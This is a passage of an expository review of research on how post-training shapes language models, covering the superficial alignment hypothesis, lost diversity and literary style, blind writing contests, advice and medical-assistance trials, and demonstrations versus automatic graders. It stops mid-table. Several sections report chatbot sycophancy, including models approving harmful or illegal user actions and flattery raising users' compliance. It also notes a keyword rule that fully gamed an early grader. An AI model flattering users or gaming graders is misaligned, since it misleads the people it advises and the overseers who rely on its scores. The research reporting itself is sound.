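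"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 requests with good answers, without any preference training. People then compared the new model's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 requests. They rated the answer from the new model, LIMA, at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through preference training. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

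These results show how well a good base model can perform after training on a thousand demonstrations, but they don't isolate the effect of later training. LIMA and DaVinci003 came from different base models, so LIMA's lead may reflect better pretraining. The demonstrations had also gone through a lot of human grading, since Zhou and colleagues took many of them from the highest-voted answers on internet forums and picked others by hand. In a separate test with a smaller model, filtering forum answers for quality and style raised scores by half a point on a 1-to-6 scale.

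*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) supports the hypothesis but casts doubt on human ratings as evidence for it. Open models trained to imitate the outputs of stronger commercial chatbots picked up their style and became better at following instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid online workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The people who compared LIMA with other chatbots were also online workers, so they too may have given it credit for sounding like a good assistant.

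In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared a chatbot with its base model token by token to look for the effects of later training. They had the chatbot answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each point, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far and checked how it ranked the chatbot's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time.

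Most of the tokens to which the base model gave a low probability were stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. Both models usually predicted the same words when stating facts. Their predictions differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

Counting tokens understates the importance of later training, though, because a few tokens can determine the rest. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 16 would be outside the base model's top three. The base model also predicts each of the others from what the chatbot has already written. Without that text, it might have repeated the question or added new questions, which Lin and colleagues list among the common failures of base models.

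Lin and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace later training. For every request, they used the same general instructions and three example answers. With this prompt, strong base models matched or outperformed chatbots built from them, including one that had gone through preference training. But the researchers had written the examples in an organized, friendly style after noticing that people liked this about ChatGPT and GPT-4. The prompt therefore included some of what developers had learned about people's tastes from preference training.

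Later studies found limits to the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what models learn in later training and gave only that part to base models. This made their answers safe and inoffensive, but the base models still did worse than the fully trained models on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

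Critics of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis had pointed out that models need a lot of later training to reach their best results on many tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis has been hard to test because words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were too vague. It instead measures, roughly, how long a program has to be to get a certain score on a task with the model's help. For two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, strong performance was already possible after pretraining, but after later training it took a much shorter program.

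The evidence on summaries fits the view that later training mainly draws out existing skills. Base models could write decent summaries when given examples, and supervised models could write better ones when a grader chose among many attempts. Later training made good summaries the normal result. The evidence that later training adds more than style comes mainly from mathematics and factual questions. These experiments don't settle whether the long reinforcement learning used to train more recent reasoning models also mainly draws out existing skills.

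### What later training took away

Later training made models worse at some things. Preference training at first lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four versions that had gone through later training, three of them with the Tulu 3 method, and found that the later versions gave less varied answers. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all four answered 7 far too often. The base model also slightly favoured 7, so later training seems to have exaggerated a habit from pretraining.

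In games such as rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player is easier to beat. In the hide-and-seek test, the model picked one of several hiding places and its opponent searched one of them. In both games, the opponent could see the probability of each of the model's possible moves. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
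|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, demonstrations only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own chatbot | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Training on a chosen set of demonstrations made the model more predictable, and preference training increased this effect. Reinforcement learning, the final stage of the Tulu method, changed little.

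West and Potts also had three of the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems on everyday topics. Readers compared the poems in pairs, choosing the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred in separate sets of comparisons. They rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Its winning poem about coffee includes the words "neurotransmitters go insane", while one from a tuned model begins, "Rich aroma fills the air".

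Readers' general preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so a model trained on such preferences would probably become more pleasant but not more original. The test included only 60 poems, and most of the base model's poems were not popular. Their median rank for general preference was 10.5 in contests of 15 poems.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured style on a larger scale. They gave models the first 500 words or so of thousands of English texts, from academic articles to film scripts, and asked them to write another 500 words in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, counting 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

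The Llama 3 base models used most of these features about as often as people did. Compared with people, the instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, used two to five times as many clauses like "evading Show's heavy blows", attached to the end or middle of a sentence, and 1.5 to 2 times as many abstract nouns such as "destruction" and "consumption". GPT-4o used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre. Larger models were not noticeably closer to human style than smaller ones.

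A fairly simple classifier could tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, and the instruction-tuned models' texts well over 90% of the time. Clark and colleagues had found that readers couldn't tell the writing of GPT-3, also a base model, from human writing. Imitating style is therefore one skill that models learned in pretraining and partly lost in later training.

The test favours base models, because pretraining teaches them to continue a text. Base models also made mistakes that a chatbot's users wouldn't accept, and one used the name Deborah 308 times in a single text. Since OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, only the Llama comparison shows directly that later training changed the style.

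*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports a similar pattern in news writing. Newer instruction-tuned models used less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than older models without instruction tuning. The Llama results are stronger evidence, because this comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from other differences between the newer and older models.

### When a company puts coding first

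Model developers also have to decide which skills to work on. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026).

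Sam Altman attributed the problems with GPT-5.2's writing to OpenAI's decision to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", and hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

Altman gave no measurements, and he didn't say that writing was harder to train than coding. His account fits Karpathy's view that a model's strengths depend partly on what its developer chooses to work on. A company may still choose coding partly because it can measure progress there far more easily than in prose. If so, writing could fall behind even if models could learn it just as well.

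## Blind comparisons with human writers and advisers

The people who complained about GPT-5.2's prose knew that a model had written it. In a blind comparison, readers choose between texts without knowing where each one came from, so their opinion of AI has less influence on the result. The tests of GPT-3's news articles were blind too, but they measured whether casual readers could spot a machine. In later experiments, readers judged which text was better, and some experiments compared models with trained writers.

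### Fifty authors and their imitators

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well 28 writers and three models from 2024 imitated literary style. Nearly all the writers came from leading American master's programs in creative writing, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood.

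Writers and models worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the work of the author they were imitating, a description of that author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage by that author. The new passage had to follow the summary. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, and the researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with one by a model.

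The same 28 writers judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated readers recruited online. For quality, the judges saw the two passages and chose the better written one. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its voice.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time. The odds for the AI passage are then 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or 2.85, and the odds for the human passage are 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or 0.35. Dividing 2.85 by 0.35 gives an odds ratio of about 8.1. A ratio of 1 means readers chose AI and human passages equally often, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human passages.

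Odds ratios of this kind can make readers' preferences sound stronger than they were. With a ratio of 8.1, readers chose the AI passage nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The table therefore also gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI passage. The paper reports these percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

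| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

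When the models worked only from instructions, trained writers clearly preferred the human passages. General readers saw no difference in style and already liked the models' writing slightly better.

The trained writers also agreed with one another far more often than the general readers did. For the prompted models, the trained writers' kappa (like alpha, 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality. The general readers' was 0.10 and 0.08, so one general reader's choice is of almost no use in predicting another's.

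Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons judges gave in the same experiment, using a panel of 131 general readers. These readers often praised a passage because it "flows well" or was "easier to follow". One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so this reader was objecting to something the writer had imitated correctly.

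Trained writers gave longer explanations, quoted the text more, and paid attention to the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether a passage explained too much. They also doubted their own judgments. In interviews after the experiment, one worried about "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more unusual one.

### More imitation, with no score for quality

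The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors from the list, making a separate model for each author. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained each model to reproduce the author's real passage when asked to write one with that content in the author's style. The training text excluded the originals of the contest passages.

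Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. They had chosen the prompted models' passages 29% of the time for style and 27% for quality, but chose the fine-tuned model's 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon took the majority vote of three trained writers for each pair, human passages won on quality in 82.7% of pairs against the prompted models, but AI passages won in 62.2% after fine-tuning.

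The trained writers agreed with one another even more about quality after the fine-tuning, with a kappa of 0.67. They usually preferred the same passage in a pair, so their 58% reflects many clear wins and clear losses for the AI rather than pairs that were too close to call.

Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, also flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned model's passages, compared with 97% of the prompted models' passages. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged none of the fine-tuned model's passages and 91% of the prompted models'. In comparisons with the prompted models, trained writers were much less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more AI-like, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer made a measurable difference.

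This comes close to a direct test of the verifiability thesis. Literary style is hard to score, and the general readers' choices show how noisy cheap human grading would be. During fine-tuning on the books, the model only learned to imitate an admired author's words, as in pretraining, and no person or program graded its drafts. Readers then preferred its writing to that of trained writers.

However, GPT-4o had already gone through preference training, so the fine-tuning may have undone habits from that stage as well as teaching it something new. The disappearance of clichés fits this explanation. Some of the 30 authors' books may also have been in GPT-4o's original training text. Fine-tuning a base model in the same way would help separate these causes, but the experiment didn't include one.

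Imitation is central to both explanations, though. If the fine-tuning taught the model to write like these authors, it did so without a grader. If it mostly removed a chatbot's habits, much of the underlying ability probably came from pretraining, and training on graded outputs had been hiding it. But preference training may still have helped, for example by teaching the model to follow the detailed summary of what the passage should contain.

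People had already judged the writing that the model imitated. Of the 50 authors on the full list, 34 had won a major prize, and editors had worked on their books before publication. Like the Reddit votes used to select GPT-2's training text, the prizes and editing helped provide good examples but did not score the model's own writing.

Authors with more published work were no easier to imitate. But all of these authors had published books, so we don't know how well the method would work with only a few pages of someone's writing. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating text was $81 per author.

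### How far the result reaches

The experiment has other limits that make the models' win less general than it sounds. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, so the reversal depends on 30 AI passages, each of which the researchers compared with three human ones. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is also uneven, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones all came from GPT-4o and covered 30.

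Chakrabarty and Dhillon calculate that the models were fine-tuned on an average of 583 times as many tokens as their prompts contained. The human writers received only the 20 excerpts, although they could choose which authors to imitate and may have known the books. A writer who had spent years studying one author would have been a stronger opponent.

The contest also tested only part of what a novelist does. Neither side had to invent characters or events, because the summary supplied them, and neither had to write in a new voice. Readers never compared the AI passages with the authors' own for quality, because they might have recognized the originals or found them online. The results therefore show only that readers often preferred the fine-tuned model's imitations to those of skilled younger writers, not that the model wrote as well as Atwood or Rushdie.

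Imitating ordinary people may be harder. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested how well models could imitate more than 400 everyday writers. A model received a few samples of someone's writing and a summary of what to write, but no description of the person's style. Models could partly imitate people's news writing and email but struggled with informal writing from blogs and forums.

That difficulty may come from having too few samples to learn one person's habits, and later training may also pull a chatbot towards its usual style. Informal writing is plentiful online, so a general shortage of examples doesn't explain the difficulty. The literary contest gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to help, since prompted models did badly there too, at least with trained readers. But most people haven't written enough for the same test, and a friend might notice mistakes that a stranger would miss.

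### Whole stories and books

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because they thought models couldn't yet control plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, though they expected this to change. They also mention a blind quiz in *The New York Times* from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared short passages and 54% preferred the AI's. In their own study, general readers showed a similarly slight preference for the prompted models.

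General readers also seem to like complete short stories by AI. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports on an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in which 1,682 people rated short stories for quality and how engaging they were. Readers rated the AI stories higher, especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them.

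That last finding suggests that labels affect ratings, but the evidence is mixed. In *Know Your Author* (2026), stories labelled as human-written averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI-written 4.52, and those with no label 4.37. These differences could be due to chance, and if readers were simply biased against AI, the unlabelled stories should have scored between the other two, not below both. With blind tests, researchers don't have to guess how large such a bias is.

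Studies that look at how stories work find clearer differences. *StoryScope* (2026) turned more than 10,000 published human stories into writing prompts, gave these to five models, and compared the narrative choices in the human and AI stories rather than their wording. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. The five models' stories were similar to one another and different from the human ones. After the researchers edited the stories for style, a classifier could still separate human from AI stories, scoring 93.9 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

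A story isn't bad just because software can recognize it as AI-written. A blind test that gives each reader one or two stories would miss that thousands of other AI stories make the same choices. This repetition matters more to people who read a lot of AI fiction or hope for something original.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured how predictable a story's ending becomes as the story goes on, comparing fiction from *The New Yorker* with amateur stories and with stories by models that had done well on EQ-Bench, a creative writing test. The *New Yorker* stories stayed uncertain until close to the end, while the models' stories became predictable well before it, a difference that readers might notice within a single story. The models tended to answer questions almost as soon as their stories raised them, while the professional authors left them partly open.

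The comparison favored the human writers, because the models wrote each story in one go from a short prompt, while *New Yorker* authors typically revise for months and need the approval of the magazine's editors. But the paper also argues that the grader, EQ-Bench, rewards what models already do well, such as writing fluent prose and following instructions, and leaves out narrative tension. Training a model to score well on such a test might not make its stories any less predictable.

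Translation makes longer blind tests easier, because the original author has already supplied the plot. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers compared two English translations of 8,000-word excerpts from Japanese, Polish and French books, one by a professional and one by a system built on language models. When they read without interruption, they preferred the professional's version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. When they compared the versions closely, section by section, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases, or 68%.

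Close reading was therefore a more reliable test, partly because it produced many more comparisons. But close reading may also have drawn attention to differences that matter less to someone absorbed in a story. The 19 of 30 figure is more relevant to the pleasure of reading a book, but measuring it well would require a much larger group of readers.

### What readers buy

Sales offer some evidence about whole books, although no experimenter controls what buyers see. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the AI detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped write them, so many buyers probably didn't know.

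Books in which Pangram attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of copies sold around their release. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the sample and 71.7% of sales. An average book with substantial AI text therefore sold about half as many copies as one with none. The difference was larger among the best-selling 5% of books, only 10% of which had substantial AI text.

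Some books with substantial AI text sold very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year. Such books' share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, partly because there were many more of them.

Sales are a poor measure of writing quality, since they also depend on the cover, price, advertising and the author's existing readers. People who publish dozens of AI books a year may spend less effort on each. Some of the books that the study counts as human may also contain AI text that its detector, a newer version of Pangram, missed. An earlier version missed nearly all the passages by fine-tuned models in the literary contest.

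The market study also looked for rare phrases that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of web text. These phrases covered 41.6% of the text of the 200 top-selling books with substantial AI text, 37.2% of the text of top sellers with no AI text, and 19.1% of the text of prize-winning and shortlisted literary fiction. Both groups of top sellers thus shared more of their distinctive wording with earlier books than the literary fiction did. On this measure, the AI books were much closer to the genre fiction they competed with than to literary fiction.

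### Advice that people like

Comparisons of advice are harder to interpret, because advice can make a good impression without being useful. Models are good at making that impression.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared language models' advice on well-being with the top-voted advice on Reddit, in two studies with 210 participants in total. They ranked the models' advice higher overall, and for effectiveness, warmth and whether they would want to ask the same source again. The Reddit comments were a fairly strong baseline because other users had voted for them, but people had written them for free, not as professional advisers.

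The same comparison gives little evidence that newer models please people more. GPT-4o beat the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The experts also judged "effectiveness" by impression, because nobody tracked what happened to people who took the advice.

Warmth can come partly from agreeing with people. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research in *Science* that found chatbots tended to approve of what users had done, even when it was harmful or illegal. Myra Cheng, who led the research, said that AI advice by default "does not tell people that they're wrong". According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that several models were more sycophantic than people giving advice online, and that sycophantic advice can change how users feel about their relationships with others.

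If someone describes a quarrel with a sister and leaves out their own part in it, a sympathetic reply may look kind and sensible to a reader who sees only the question and the answer. A friend who knows the family might give less pleasant but more useful advice. Imitation can teach a model what sympathetic advice sounds like, but the text it learns from rarely records whether the quarrel ended.

Psychiatry gives a sharper contrast between manner and competence. *MentalHospital* (2026) had 12 language models, 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees take part in simulated psychiatric appointments. On expressed empathy, the best model scored 2.16 and the experts 1.22. The best models also scored higher for diagnostic rigour and for the suitability of the treatment they proposed, while the experts were better at conducting the interview.

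However, the trainees outscored the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures of clinical competence, and the experts outscored it by 37. The experts may have scored low on empathy partly because their questioning was efficient and goal-directed. A patient who could judge only how the conversation felt might prefer the model even though its assessment was worse.

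### Advice that people follow

To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to follow people after they receive it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. In the ninth, the control, they talked about their hobbies.

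Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. The rate was only slightly lower when the stakes were high, and it stayed above 60% even for the most serious problems and the most consequential advice. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The researchers could not attribute any lasting change in well-being to following the advice. They measured well-being by combining several questionnaires. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the estimated difference was −0.02 (uncertainty range −0.07 to 0.04), so discussing a problem was about as good for people as discussing a hobby.

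On a five-point scale of whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it rated it about one point higher than people who didn't, and their well-being also improved more. But the same was true in the hobby group, which served as the control. The model gave some advice there too, and 59.5% of participants reported following it. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed these differences to the advice.

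The trial doesn't show that the advice was bad. Only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter removed these before participants saw them. One short conversation may also be too little to change a person's well-being, and most participants didn't have severe problems. The trial also doesn't show that a friend or a counsellor would have done better, because nobody received human advice and every group had a conversation.

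Chatbots can look more helpful when their effects are measured sooner. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared brief chatbot conversations about emotional topics with journaling about the same topics, and found that the conversations raised people's happiness in the moment. This can be consistent with less favorable results after a longer wait, because a pleasant conversation may improve someone's mood for an afternoon without solving their problem.

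The UK trial also shows why it is hard to grade advice by its outcomes. One comparison took thousands of people and several weeks, and the difference was too close to zero to favour either side. Developers who need many scores can far more easily collect ratings of how helpful a reply sounds, though these don't measure outcomes. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them more, although this doesn't prove that the flattery was the cause.

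People are somewhat sensitive to the quality of advice. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment in which participants were much less likely to adopt moral advice when an AI system justified it badly. But a model can also learn to imitate good reasons, and a convincing argument for a course of action doesn't guarantee that it will work out well.

### Correct answers that didn't reach the patient

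Medical questions allow a stricter test, because doctors can agree in advance on what a good answer is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

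Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four others listed the relevant conditions without seeing the first group's answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
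|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.76 times as high for people without a language model as for people with one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, so their knowledge was clearly not the main problem.

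Some of that knowledge went unused because the models lacked information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's opening message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would usually ask about what was missing, but these models often didn't ask enough. As a result, they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

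The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34% of the suggestions were correct, and participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

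Both replies might seem plausible to someone without medical training, since lying down in a dark room is sensible advice for a migraine. A blind panel of ordinary readers, judging the replies by how they sounded, might have rated them about equally, even though one could have led to a patient's death.

All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, but the usual tests would not necessarily show whether they are. Bean and colleagues compared how well people did when using the models with the models' own scores on medical exam questions about the same topics. The exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and had little connection with people's results.

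The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real participants, and the two sets of results corresponded only weakly. Exam questions and simulated patients are both much cheaper than a trial with 1,298 people, and a developer can run them automatically. In this study, both methods measured how much the models knew but largely did not measure whether a worried person could get a useful answer from a model.

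## Demonstrations against automatic graders on the same task

A cleaner way to test whether a model learns more from a grader than from examples is to try both methods on the same task. Comparing models at different stages of training can't fully show this, because each stage usually has its own data and goals. Researchers have run several of these same-task tests since 2025, and some have worked out in theory when both methods should produce the same model.

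### Two routes that should end at the same model

Preference training usually uses a reward model. Developers could instead train the language model directly to give the outputs people chose a higher probability than the ones they rejected. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same model under ideal conditions.

Suppose readers prefer summary A to summary B 75% of the time. On the direct route, the language model learns to make A three times as probable as B. On the longer route, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln 3, or about 1.10 points, because that gap corresponds to a 75% chance that readers prefer A. The language model is then trained to produce summaries with a high reward r while keeping its outputs varied. At the best balance between these goals, each summary's probability is proportional to e^r,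 so A is again three times as probable as B.

The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences. Training through a reward model can't add information about what people like, because the reward model scores the language model's new summaries using only what it learned from the original choices.

In practice, the longer route works better. Swamy and colleagues tested both routes with Pythia, a family of open models, using human choices between summaries of Reddit posts collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Both routes started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same training algorithm. On the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate was 10 to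 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all the human choices or only a fraction.

They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of training examples barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that the extra summaries just made learning easier. The longer route still improved the directly trained model when all the data came from a single source, so the gain didn't depend on more varied data, though reward models may benefit from it. Reward models also predicted unseen choices better than language models that had learned from the same choices, which may help explain the result.

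The remaining explanation is the generation–verification gap. In a maze, you can check a route by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If judging a summary is similarly simpler than writing one, people's choices may be enough to teach a model to judge but not to teach it directly to write. The longer method trains a judge first, then considers only ways of writing that a simple judge would rate highly. Summaries seem easy to judge, since a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size.

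Swamy and colleagues then shrank the gap in two ways. They first asked for summaries of only two words, which are hardly more complicated to write than to judge. Adding the longer route after direct training raised the win rate by only about 1%. In the second test, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary. A reward model can predict this score well only if it has learned what the human summary says, and a model that has learned that could write the summary itself. The longer route brought no improvement in this test.

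The second result matters for the verifiability thesis because ROUGE-L is quick, inexpensive and automatic. A score can have these advantages and still give the longer route no edge if judging is no simpler than writing. But both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little to improve, and a reward model that can't guess the human summary may just be a bad grader. GPT-4o ranked the two-word summaries and ROUGE-L ranked the others, so neither test used human readers. All of these experiments also trained both routes on rankings of outputs, so they compare two ways to use grades rather than grades with demonstrations.

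### When imitation learns more slowly

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared imitation and grading more directly in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. In their theory, one model imitates n correct solutions from an expert, while another writes n solutions itself and learns from their grades. Each solution can use up to H tokens and earns a point for every token remaining after it reaches the right answer, so quicker solutions score higher.

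Correct solutions to the same problem can vary a lot. One may go straight to the answer while another tries three dead ends first, and a model that imitates both learns the dead ends too. When solutions vary this much, the imitating model can fall short of the best expert by an amount proportional to H/√n, where n is the amount of data. For a simple method that uses grades, the shortfall is at most proportional to H/n. Quadrupling the data halves the first amount and cuts the second to a quarter.

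The advantage of grading also depends on the base model having a reasonable chance of writing solutions clearly better than its own average, because a grader can't reward a good solution that never appears. When solutions vary little, imitation can work better, partly because a trained grader makes mistakes. Setlur and colleagues found this on the MATH benchmark problems whose solutions varied least.

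On MATH as a whole, using a grader was more efficient than imitation. The researchers had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters write several solutions, and a trained grader chose the best. This achieved similar results to imitation with about an eighth of the computation, or a sixth of the training data. However, the examples for imitation were rather artificial. Each consisted of some of the model's own wrong solutions followed by a right one, unlike a good teacher's clear explanation.

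The theory also doesn't directly apply to prose, because it concerns solutions that earn different numbers of points, and two good essays can differ in every sentence without one being better.

### A checkable task that examples nearly solved

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) chose a task that a program can grade exactly. A model receives the settings and logs of a failed AI training run and must identify the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. It earns partial credit for each part.

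The researchers first asked whether demonstrations or rewards would teach the task better. In a short pilot, training on 1,200 demonstrations nearly solved the task, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) hardly changed the score. So before the main experiment, they changed the question, in writing, to what RLVR adds after training on demonstrations. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers variants of the task that the model had not trained on.

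| Training | Hard tasks | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RLVR only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then RLVR | 0.830 | 0.858 |

In the main planned comparison, which covered most of the hard tasks, RLVR after demonstrations added 0.22 points out of 100. The uncertainty range was −0.06 to 0.51, so the true effect could be zero. On the unfamiliar variants, it added 0.33 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.68.

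Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that the algorithm had little to learn from, though they have not yet tested this directly. The algorithm scores eight attempts at the same task and favours those that beat the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all eight get the same score. After the demonstrations, the model's three test attempts all got the same score on 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it had not fully mastered.

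The experiment was small and cost only $8.69 in computing. It used a model with 3 billion parameters and 60 steps of reward training, or fewer than 8,000 attempts. Rewards might help far more with a larger model or much longer training. The demonstrations were also perfect, because the program that generated the tasks supplied the answers. Human demonstrations would contain errors, which might leave more for a grader to correct.

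The demonstrations could be perfect because the task was so easy to check. A program that plants a fault in a training run can write the correct diagnosis as easily as it can grade one. Ease of checking therefore helped the model mainly by making good examples easy to produce. An exact grader also took some care to build. In an early version, the tasks revealed their answers, and a simple keyword rule got a perfect score. After the researchers fixed this, the same rule scored 0.296.

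### A checklist against a stronger model's answers

Training with rewards did better than training on demonstrations in an experiment by the AI company Cohere. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow detailed instructions. One language model turned each instruction into a checklist, and another checked the answer against every item. If someone asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", an answer that meets two of the three requirements earns a reward of 2/3.

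For comparison, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The grader was the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so the demonstrations came from a stronger model than the grades did. The table shows percentage scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and on two mathematics tests.

| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
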